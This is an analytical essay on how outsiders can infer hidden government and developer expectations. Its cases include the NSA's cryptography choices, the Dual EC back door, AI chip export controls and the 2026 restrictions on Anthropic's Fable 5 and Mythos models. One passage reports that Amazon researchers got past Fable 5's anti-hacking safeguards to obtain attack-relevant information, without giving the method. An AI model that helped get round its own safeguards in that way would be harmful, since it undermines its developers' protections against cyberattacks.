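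Schneier had guessed that a practical quantum computer was 30 to 40 years away, and abandoned the estimate because the NSA was acting as though one would exist much sooner. He doubted the agency was close to a working prototype, since Snowden's documents showed it spending little on the research. But he was certain that it expected quantum computers sooner than he had guessed.

That conclusion does not follow from the announcement. Schneier noted that the NSA keeps some information secret for decades, and a commenter on his post worked out the timeline. Governments had taken five years to choose one recent encryption standard and eight to choose another. If choosing quantum-resistant standards took until 2022, a secret encrypted that year that had to stay secret for 25 years would still need protection in 2047. A quantum computer built 30 years after the announcement would arrive in 2045.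 By Mosca's inequality, the NSA would have been right to start in 2015 even if it had shared Schneier's original forecast. In fact, the first main post-quantum standards did not appear until August 2024.

Koblitz and Menezes (2015), two mathematicians who had worked on elliptic curves for decades, gave the fullest analysis of the announcement in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. They rejected the idea that the NSA had worded it carelessly, because committees go over such statements sentence by sentence and because, when people asked for clarification, the agency issued a revision that was even more negative about elliptic curves. Koblitz co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, so he is not a neutral judge of whether someone has broken it, but he and Menezes gave evidence for each theory they considered.

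| Theory | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA could break elliptic curves | It had dropped the 256-bit curve from its approved list | It had endorsed curves for its own government's secrets |
| It could break RSA | The list allowed 3,072-bit RSA, which is much weaker than the 384-bit curve beside it | No direct evidence |
| It could break the new post-quantum methods | Many were complicated, and researchers had broken early versions of some | Russian and Chinese cryptographers would soon find the same weaknesses |
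| It expected a quantum computer soon | It cited "continued progress" in quantum computing | Its quantum programme was small |
| It wanted to stop agencies paying for two upgrades | An NSA official gave this explanation to a company | The announcement addressed everyone, not only agencies |
| It wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | The Cold War arms race had strained the Soviet economy | Conjecture about motives |
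| It wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after a scandal | It did not consult its own defensive researchers | Bears on the timing more than on the change itself |

Koblitz and Menezes considered why the NSA had dropped the 256-bit curve. With the best published attack, a 384-bit curve gives the strength of a 192-bit key, which is more than the NSA requires for most secrets. If the agency knew of an attack that took the cube root of the number of points on the curve instead of the square root, the 384-bit curve would give 128 bits of strength and the 256-bit curve only about 85, so dropping the smaller curve would make sense. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had published a cube-root attack in 2013, but it needed a preliminary calculation too long to carry out. Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that the NSA had found a better version. They also suggested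 a more mundane explanation, that ordinary computers might become fast enough to threaten the 256-bit curve within a few decades.

They found a general break of elliptic curves much less plausible. At a standards meeting in December 1995, an NSA representative left to make a phone call and returned to say that the NSA considered elliptic curves secure enough for every US government agency. The NSA later approved them for protecting information up to Top Secret. If it had known of an attack, this approval would have exposed American secrets to any foreign cryptographer who found the same attack.

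The NSA's budget was evidence against an imminent quantum computer. Its quantum computing work was part of a $79.7 million programme, a tiny fraction of its spending. Koblitz and Menezes argued that an agency close to building such a machine, or worried that another country was, would have spent far more. The most quoted industry forecast at the time gave a 50% chance of a practical quantum computer within 15 years. Anyone who adopted that forecast would have moved much further from Schneier's estimate than the NSA's announcement justified, without needing any theory about the agency's motives.

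The scandal concerned a random number generator in which the NSA had hidden a back door, a secret way in. Snowden's documents exposed it in 2013 and damaged the agency's reputation on anything to do with elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes observed that the agency did not give its usual advance notice to contractors or to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards. Even researchers in the agency's own defensive branch were surprised. Koblitz and Menezes thought this suggested that the main reasons might not have been technical.

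Events since then favour the plainest reading, that the NSA thought quantum computers were a real but distant danger and wanted to prepare early. In 2022 it set 2035 as its target for finishing the move, 20 years after the announcement, which would have been a strange choice if it had expected a quantum computer soon. The government brought the federal deadline forward only in 2026. The agency has also made its own suppliers bear the cost of the change. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A government that only wanted to make its rivals waste money, or to distance itself from an embarrassing technology, would not have needed to impose this on its own suppliers.

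By December 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that could break the keys in everyday use. The median date in Mosca and Piani's latest survey falls 20 to 25 years after the announcement. So Schneier was probably right to shorten his estimate, but the NSA's deadlines give no sign that it knew this before others did.

Otto reports that days before the NSA's advisory of December 2026, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards. The method cannot break either standard in practice, but the company is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Koblitz and Menezes had warned that attacks on the new methods would not stay secret for long, although they had foreign governments in mind. The unpublished findings behind the government's request for a pause also came from outside the NSA, and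 VandeHei reports that they alarmed the agency. Its alarm is weak evidence that it did not already have the findings, since it might equally have been alarmed at losing a private advantage.

### The seeds of the elliptic curves

The longest-running suspicion was about the curves themselves. In 1997 mathematicians found that one rare class of elliptic curves was easy to break, and members of an American standards committee worried that there might be others. They decided to use curves chosen at random, which were unlikely to belong to a weak class. Random curves take a lot of computing to check, and the NSA offered to supply some.

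The committee adopted a safeguard against cheating. The NSA would pick a number, called a seed, and run it through the revised version of SHA to determine the curve. Anyone could then confirm that a curve came from its seed, and nobody could start with a weak curve and work back to a seed that produced it. But the NSA published its seeds without saying where they came from. It could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve that it secretly knew how to break. Critics asked why it had not used a source nobody would suspect, such as the digits of pi.

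Koblitz and Menezes worked out how much secret knowledge the NSA would have needed to rig a curve. If the agency could break about one in a trillion of the curves that everyone else considered safe, it would have had to try some 280 trillion seeds to find one, because only about 1 in 256 random curves passes the usual tests. The harder requirement was that outside researchers overlook a class of about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves for 18 years. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a cleverer search that needed a class of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes conceded that they had overstated how hard it would be to rig a curve, but calculated that this search would still have been beyond the NSA's computers in 1997.

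The suspicion persisted partly because the NSA had rigged another standard. Snowden's documents exposed a back door in Dual EC, a random number generator that uses two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows a number k for which Q equals k times P can predict the generator's output and work out other people's keys. The standard specified both points without explaining how the NSA had chosen them, and makers who wanted government certification had to use them. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that the agency might know k.

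The NSA's conduct over Dual EC was also hard to explain innocently. The generator was about a thousand times slower than its alternatives, yet the agency wanted it in the standards. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA did not deny receiving the money but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection.

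The best available explanation for the seeds came from people who recalled that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had generated them from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas no longer remembered the wording and died in early 2023. Later that year, Valsorda offered a prize to anyone who could find the sentences in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

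Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (16 October 2026) announced that one of the company's AI models had found the source of the seeds for the NSA's curves. The NSA had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator found on many computers, and had started it from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed and rejected any that gave an unsuitable curve. For the 256-bit curve, the clock read 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, Greenwich time, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

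Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the results with a separate program and calculated how much room the NSA had had to cheat. Each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 was a possible starting time. The agency skipped about half of the usable curves for reasons nobody has worked out, so Valsorda assumed it could have chosen any of the first 16 from each starting time. That makes about a billion possibilities, or 2³⁰, whereas Bernstein and Lange's search needed about 2⁷⁰.

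The finding clears the NSA of choosing a bad curve, but it does not show the curves are strong. In October Valsorda recommended them over their main alternative, Curve25519. The weakness Valsorda inferred from the December advisory would affect both, because it concerns 256-bit curves in general.

### Which inferences held

| What outsiders inferred | Verdict as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DES had a short key so that the NSA could search it | Probably right; it had asked for an even shorter one |
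| The DES tables hid a trap door | Wrong; they protected users from a secret attack |
| The NSA could break 40-bit exports | Right, but so could a student |
| The NSA changed SHA because it had found an attack | Probably right |
| Dual EC had a back door | Right |
| The curve seeds hid a back door | Wrong |
| The NSA was close to a quantum computer in 2015 | No evidence, and its later deadlines count against it |

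The inferences about key length held up because outsiders could check them without secret information. Diffie and Hellman could multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and compare the result with the number of possible keys. They had to guess only whether the NSA had the money and the motive, and it plainly had both.

Six years before the leak, Shumow and Ferguson described how a backdoor in Dual EC would work, and the agency's preference for such a slow generator had no good innocent explanation. But nobody ever identified a class of weak curves that included the NSA's. The case against those curves rested on the agency's failure to explain its choices, and engineers often fail to explain theirs. If they left a number unexplained in 95 percent of rigged standards and 60 percent of honest ones, the omission would be only about 1.6 times as likely in a rigged standard as in an honest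 one. The NSA's record justified more suspicion, but Dual EC and the payment to RSA both came after 2001, and different officials ran the agency's defensive branch when it generated the curves.

Any foreign government that discovered a mathematical break of DES or elliptic curves could have used it, so the NSA would have endangered the Americans it advised by recommending a system it knew had such a flaw. Dual EC was safe for the agency to recommend because only someone who knew k could exploit its weakness. Outsiders who asked whether other countries could use a suspected weakness would have trusted the DES tables more and Dual EC less.

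The NSA's unexplained changes on behalf of its own users deserve particular attention because they can reflect attacks that only the agency knows about. It probably altered SHA because of such an attack, and it certainly kept the reasons for the DES tables secret because of one. Outsiders therefore had some reason to suspect another when it dropped the 256-bit curve in 2015. Eleven years later, no evidence has emerged that the agency had such an attack, but the public took 16 years to learn about the attack on DES.

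## What do export controls on chips and AI models reveal about governments' expectations?

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption stayed the same while computers got faster, until a student could break the encryption it allowed. Other export controls have become outdated in the same way. A fixed numerical limit reflects what officials believed the year they set it, and products can later exceed it without anyone in government having formed a view of them.

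### Limits that ordinary products outgrew

In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. It could perform more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second, the limit above which the United States restricted computer exports to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. The Clinton administration had set that limit in 1995 to keep supercomputers out of foreign weapons programmes. Apple made an advertisement featuring tanks, in which it boasted that the government had classed the G4 as a weapon. President Clinton had announced a higher limit that July, but Congress required a six-month wait, so it took effect only in January 2000.

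If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about six times faster in the 46 months between October 1995, when officials set the speed limit, and August 1999, when the G4 went on sale. A desktop computer that ran at a sixth of the limit in October 1995 would therefore have had a successor at roughly the limit by August 1999.

Japan applied a similar rule to Sony's PlayStation 2 games console. Within weeks of the console's release there in March 2000, the trade ministry decided that exporters needed permission to ship it in quantity, because its graphics processor could in principle help to guide a missile. Sony got permission, and the console reached American shops that October.

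The restrictions on Apple's and Sony's products showed only how much computing power officials had once thought a weapons designer would need, not that either company had built something of new military importance. A recently revised limit is much better evidence of what officials think now.

### What officials had in mind in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* lists the official aims as limiting China's access to chips with military uses, its work on supercomputers and its ability to manufacture advanced chips. Previously, the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, so the performance limits rose as American chips improved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale". According to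 CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, he said in September 2022 that the country now needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

That change gives a fixed limit a different meaning. In 1999, a limit that stayed the same while computers improved was an oversight, and Clinton was already correcting it. After 2022, officials wanted the gap between the limit and the best American chip to widen every year.

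There is good evidence that officials had AI in mind when they imposed the chip controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and says "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials were concerned about scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. The rule's design fits this account. It restricted chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Fast data exchange matters most when thousands of chips work on one task, such as training a large language model. But simulating a nuclear explosion is also such a task, so outsiders could not have determined from the design alone that officials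 were thinking about AI.

The October 2022 US rule restricting chip exports to China came out nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT. Outsiders who read it as a sign that the government expected computing power to drive AI would have been right, and ahead of most of the public. That expectation was already public, since researchers at OpenAI had published scaling laws in 2020 and much of the industry believed them. The rule showed that officials had accepted this theory, but not when they expected powerful AI. They could have thought a lead in AI was worth protecting even if they saw only a small chance that the technology would decide a war.

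Companies quickly adapted to the limits. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, sold China versions that exchanged data more slowly to stay within the rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on some of them. In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by total performance, performance for their size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed them for data centres. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the new test also covered gaming chips and slower data-centre chips, well beyond those needed to train the most advanced models. Buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. After 2023, therefore, controls on a particular chip were weaker evidence that officials considered it important.

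### A rule withdrawn and a ban reversed

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, controlled some AI models. The rule covered a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, if the developer kept them private and the training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best one whose weights anyone could download. This limit would have risen as downloadable models improved, so it could not have become outdated as the 2,000 figure did.

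The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials called it too complicated and said it would damage relations with friendly countries. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were arranging to buy large numbers of American chips. Different officials had written the rule, so its withdrawal does not show that anyone in government had lowered their expectations of AI.

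The H20 is a better test because the same administration restricted its sale to China and then agreed to allow it. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed.

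The chip did not change between April and July, and nothing happened in those three months to make AI look less promising. Trade bargaining explains both the reversal and its timing. An outsider who raised an estimate of AI's military importance because of the April ban, then lowered it in July, would have been reacting to the trade talks rather than to any change in AI.

### Does loosening show lower expectations?

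In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the H20. Sullivan told The New York Times, "This decision is nuts." According to Brookings, the terms of the sales limited exports to half the number sold to American customers, required sellers to check that buyers would not use the chips for military purposes, and gave the U.S. government 25 percent of the price.

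Brookings describes an article in *Foreign Affairs* in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that much depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, or level off. If superintelligence is near, a delay of a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, and Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as officials could enforce them. Brookings accepts the reasoning but thinks progress had levelled off by February 2026. On that view, the controls lost American companies the world's largest chip market and protected little.

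The claim about progress did not hold up for long. In April Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and by June American officials were treating such models as a threat to national security. But the article's author argues for loosening export controls and does not say that the administration loosened them for the same reason. If officials had approved H200 exports because they expected little of AI, they should have reconsidered when their expectations rose.

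The US government seems not to have tightened its limits on chip sales to China as it grew more worried about AI after December. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to China, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports. Sales had reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kessler's bureau had meanwhile barred foreigners from two American AI models, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed staff to approve the H200 sales faster.

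The two policies can coexist because someone can misuse a finished model the day they get access to it, whereas chips contribute to new models over months or years. Even so, the combination is hard to reconcile with a government basing its chip policy on how powerful it expects AI to become. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the administration, expresses disbelief that it wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain.

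Several other explanations fit better. AsiaOne's account emphasises diplomacy and lobbying. Trump announced the change after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for it for months. Revenue alone is unlikely to have decided the matter, because a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is small beside the federal budget.

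Officials may also have judged that the H200 mattered less by then. By December 2025 Nvidia was selling American customers the faster Blackwell chips, which remained off limits to China. Allowing the previous generation resembles the old sliding scale, which raised the limit as the technology advanced. A government that wanted to stay one generation ahead could approve the H200 without changing its expectations of what AI would do.

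Officials may also loosen controls because they doubt the controls work. Brookings notes that Chinese companies built strong models despite the restrictions, one of them entirely on domestic chips. To apply the break-even formula, suppose that ending a control brings $10 billion in sales and diplomatic gains, and that a rival's lead in AI would cost the United States $1 trillion. If officials think the control would prevent half of that loss, ending it makes sense only if they put the probability of the loss at 2 percent or less. If they think it would prevent only 2 percent of the loss, ending it makes sense at any probability up to 50 percent. An official who expects superintelligence soon might therefore still loosen chip controls if they think the controls are ineffective.

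Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of chip controls may have sped up China's efforts to build cheap, self-sufficient AI. They write that Chinese models with downloadable weights grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. The figure reflects price and openness as well as quality, and nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited American chips. Still, their argument shows that people can favour ending chip controls for reasons unrelated to when superintelligence will arrive.

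### Why Beijing held back better chips

Selling H200 chips to China required Beijing's cooperation as well as American approval. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200 because it wanted them to buy domestic chips, even though the H200 outperforms them. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as the best evidence that Beijing is not pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, as fast as it can. They reason that a country trying to maximise its AI capability above all else would not refuse a better chip.

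The inference is sound but limited. Beijing accepted a real setback for Chinese companies, which were short of computing power. That would have been a strange choice for leaders who expected the next year or two to decide the contest.

China's choice to buy or refuse imported chips reveals more about when its planners expect AI to be decisive than about how powerful they think it will become. Suppose that Chinese companies get 100 units of computing power a year from domestic chips, and that imports would raise this to 150 in 2027. The lost sales would slow the domestic chip industry, which would then supply 200 units in 2030 instead of 300. A planner who expects 2027 to be the decisive year will buy the imports, and one who expects it to be 2030 will refuse them, even if both expect the same superintelligence.

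Beijing also had good reason not to rely on Washington, which had banned the H20 and then reversed the ban within three months. A Chinese planner who expected powerful AI very soon might still refuse the H200, fearing that another ban could cut off companies that depended on it when they most needed the chips.

Beijing did not refuse the chips completely either. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries went ahead in August, and that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could presumably still use those chips in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November awaiting approval. Nvidia then said it was no longer shipping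 the chips to China and did not explain why.

Chinese companies and their government evidently wanted different things. The companies' demand for H200s is better evidence of what AI developers in China expect from AI in the near term than the import policy, which also reflects Beijing's plans for its chip industry.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking.

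*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models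 for everyone.

The order is worded around foreigners probably more because of the law than because officials feared foreigners in particular. Export controls were the quickest power the Commerce Department had, and they apply to foreigners. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the legal authorities cited in the letter were never designed for a publicly available AI service.

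Officials and unnamed sources gave several grounds for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the administration also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report of an earlier dispute over Anthropic giving access to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, also citing the Post, report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

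If the Post is right, Amazon's finding affected the timing of the order more than the decision to restrict. An outsider who used Amazon's report to infer what had alarmed the government would then have been looking at the wrong evidence.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in tests of this claim, three less capable models, one of them Chinese, found every vulnerability in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku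 4.5, could do the same.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat much of the test on models that were already public. The result addresses only part of the government's concern. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a more serious bypass could expose abilities that no other public model has. The results show that Amazon had not found such a bypass.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. According to DW, citing Reuters, Lutnick's letter tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. The government's confidence in the safeguards and in the company changed between the two letters, while the underlying model's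 abilities stayed the same.

Some critics saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Ball could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

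### Sensitive capability or new capability?

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two rules the government might have been applying. Under an incremental-risk rule, officials restrict a model if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools allow. Under a capability-based rule, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic's defence assumes the first rule, because under the second it makes no difference that GPT-5.5 could produce the same results.

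Outsiders learn much less from a restriction under a capability-based rule, because nearly every advanced model can do something sensitive. Suppose 100 models come out, of which 10 have a dangerous ability that nothing else matches, 70 have a sensitive ability that is already widespread, and 20 have neither. A capability-based rule restricts 80 of them, including the 10 with a new dangerous ability. Learning that a model is restricted therefore raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that it has such an ability only from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

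Now suppose officials restrict only models they judge to have a new ability. They correctly restrict 9 of the 10 models that have one and wrongly restrict 9 of the other 90. Half of the 18 restricted models have a new ability, so a restriction raises the probability that a model has one from 10 to 50 percent, a likelihood ratio of 9. Under the broader rule, the ratio is about 1.3.

Officials may still prefer the broader rule. Hoefer points out that judging whether a model adds anything new requires current knowledge of AI worldwide, while checking for a sensitive ability is far easier. Officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may also end up acting after it has spread.

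The government did not publish the rule it used in June, so outsiders had to infer it from how officials treated other models, such as GPT-5.5, which they did not restrict. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That sounds like a rule about new capability, although the order was prompted by evidence of something many models could do. The most natural reading is that officials worried about what Mythos could do and took Amazon's report as a sign that its safeguards might not contain it.

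### The preview of GPT-5.6

A second case came within two weeks. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A source said they intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned the general release for 9 July, after the government had tested the model.

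Outsiders could have combined the request with the official's earlier remark and guessed, roughly correctly, that GPT-5.6 was about as good at hacking as Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, GPT-5.6 found flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI published these results when the preview began, so outsiders who guessed from the restriction would have known only about a day early.

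The delay of GPT-5.6 also suggests that the June order against Anthropic was not only a punishment. OpenAI was on good terms with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a summit the week before, so spite towards Anthropic would not explain the delay. Officials were evidently worried about hacking. But they treated the two companies very differently. Anthropic got a legal order with 90 minutes' warning after its model was already on sale, while OpenAI got a request before release that it could describe as voluntary. This may be partly because OpenAI had shown the government its model for a month beforehand.

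Previews like this could become routine. Fortune (2026) describes an executive order, signed earlier in June, that set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. If every leading model goes through such a review, outsiders will learn little from the fact that a particular model was reviewed. An unusually long review would still be informative, though a backlog could also cause one. OpenAI objected to the process becoming a "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

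### What officials knew for themselves

A government restriction is most informative to outsiders when officials know something the companies have not made public, as they did with the Mythos models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that an official told the Associated Press that Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a stronger account. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had described the model breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems. The journalist who first reported the remark later explained that this was an authorised test in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. Finding a weakness is easier than exploiting one, so the official's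 account implies less ability than Warner's and is safer to rely on.

On other points the officials depended on companies, sometimes on rivals or investors of the company they were restricting.

| What officials believed | Where they got it |
|---|---|
| More computing power would drive AI progress (2022) | Largely published research and industry opinion |
| Mythos could find flaws in secure systems | Their own tests |
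| Users could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon, possibly with a check by the NSA |
| A group linked to China had used Mythos | Unknown |
| Fable 5's safeguards were strong overall | Tests by a Commerce Department centre, as reported by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 was comparable to Mythos | OpenAI's briefings and the government's own preview |

The evidence for the NSA's check is thin. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes an unnamed White House official who said that Amazon's findings went to the agency and that officials felt they had "proof". That would explain why they rejected Anthropic's argument so quickly. But the agency could have confirmed that the bypass worked without checking the disputed point, which was whether weaker models gave the same answers.

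Anthropic may also have contributed to officials' alarm. It had said for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". To the extent that the order rested on Anthropic's warnings, an outsider who had already raised an estimate because of them should not have raised it again when the government acted. The government's tests are separate evidence and should also be given weight.

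Governments may base future restrictions on less information. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Amazon's report had led to the withdrawal of a product made by a company in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion. If companies share less, officials will have to rely more on their own tests. Each restriction would then be more independent of what companies say in public, but officials might not know about some of the abilities that most need restricting.

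## What does it mean when a developer withholds a model?

Anthropic withheld the first of the Mythos models two months before the US government restricted them. A developer that withholds a model has usually measured what it can do, whereas officials often depend on a company's briefings. But the developer also writes the announcement, decides who may check its claims and profits if people are impressed. OpenAI faced suspicion for these reasons in 2019, when it withheld a model that is weak by today's standards.

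### GPT-2's nine-month release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in a matching style, though it often strayed from the subject. OpenAI published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the full size, but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing.

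OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released a larger version in May, one half the full size in August and the whole model on 5 November. Also in August, two master's students at Brown University published a replica of the full model that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding GPT-2 could not have kept a determined group from having such a model for long.

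By November OpenAI and its partners had studied the model for most of a year. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average, slightly above the 6.72 they gave the half-size version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought was not accurate enough to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

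OpenAI was right about the direction of the technology. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many spammers, fraudsters and owners of fake news sites began using language models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence campaigns had used its models to produce posts and articles, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so. This misuse came years after GPT-2's full release and involved much stronger models. OpenAI had also predicted in 2019 that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, citing competition as well as safety.

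An outsider in 2019 would have been right to conclude that OpenAI expected GPT-2's successors to be good enough to deceive people, but wrong to conclude that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. The restriction could not have supported a stronger conclusion, because OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model. It had no product to sell in early 2019, so it lost no revenue by waiting, and the attention may have helped it. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July.

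### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic thought that other developers would soon have similar models and that the consequences "could be severe".

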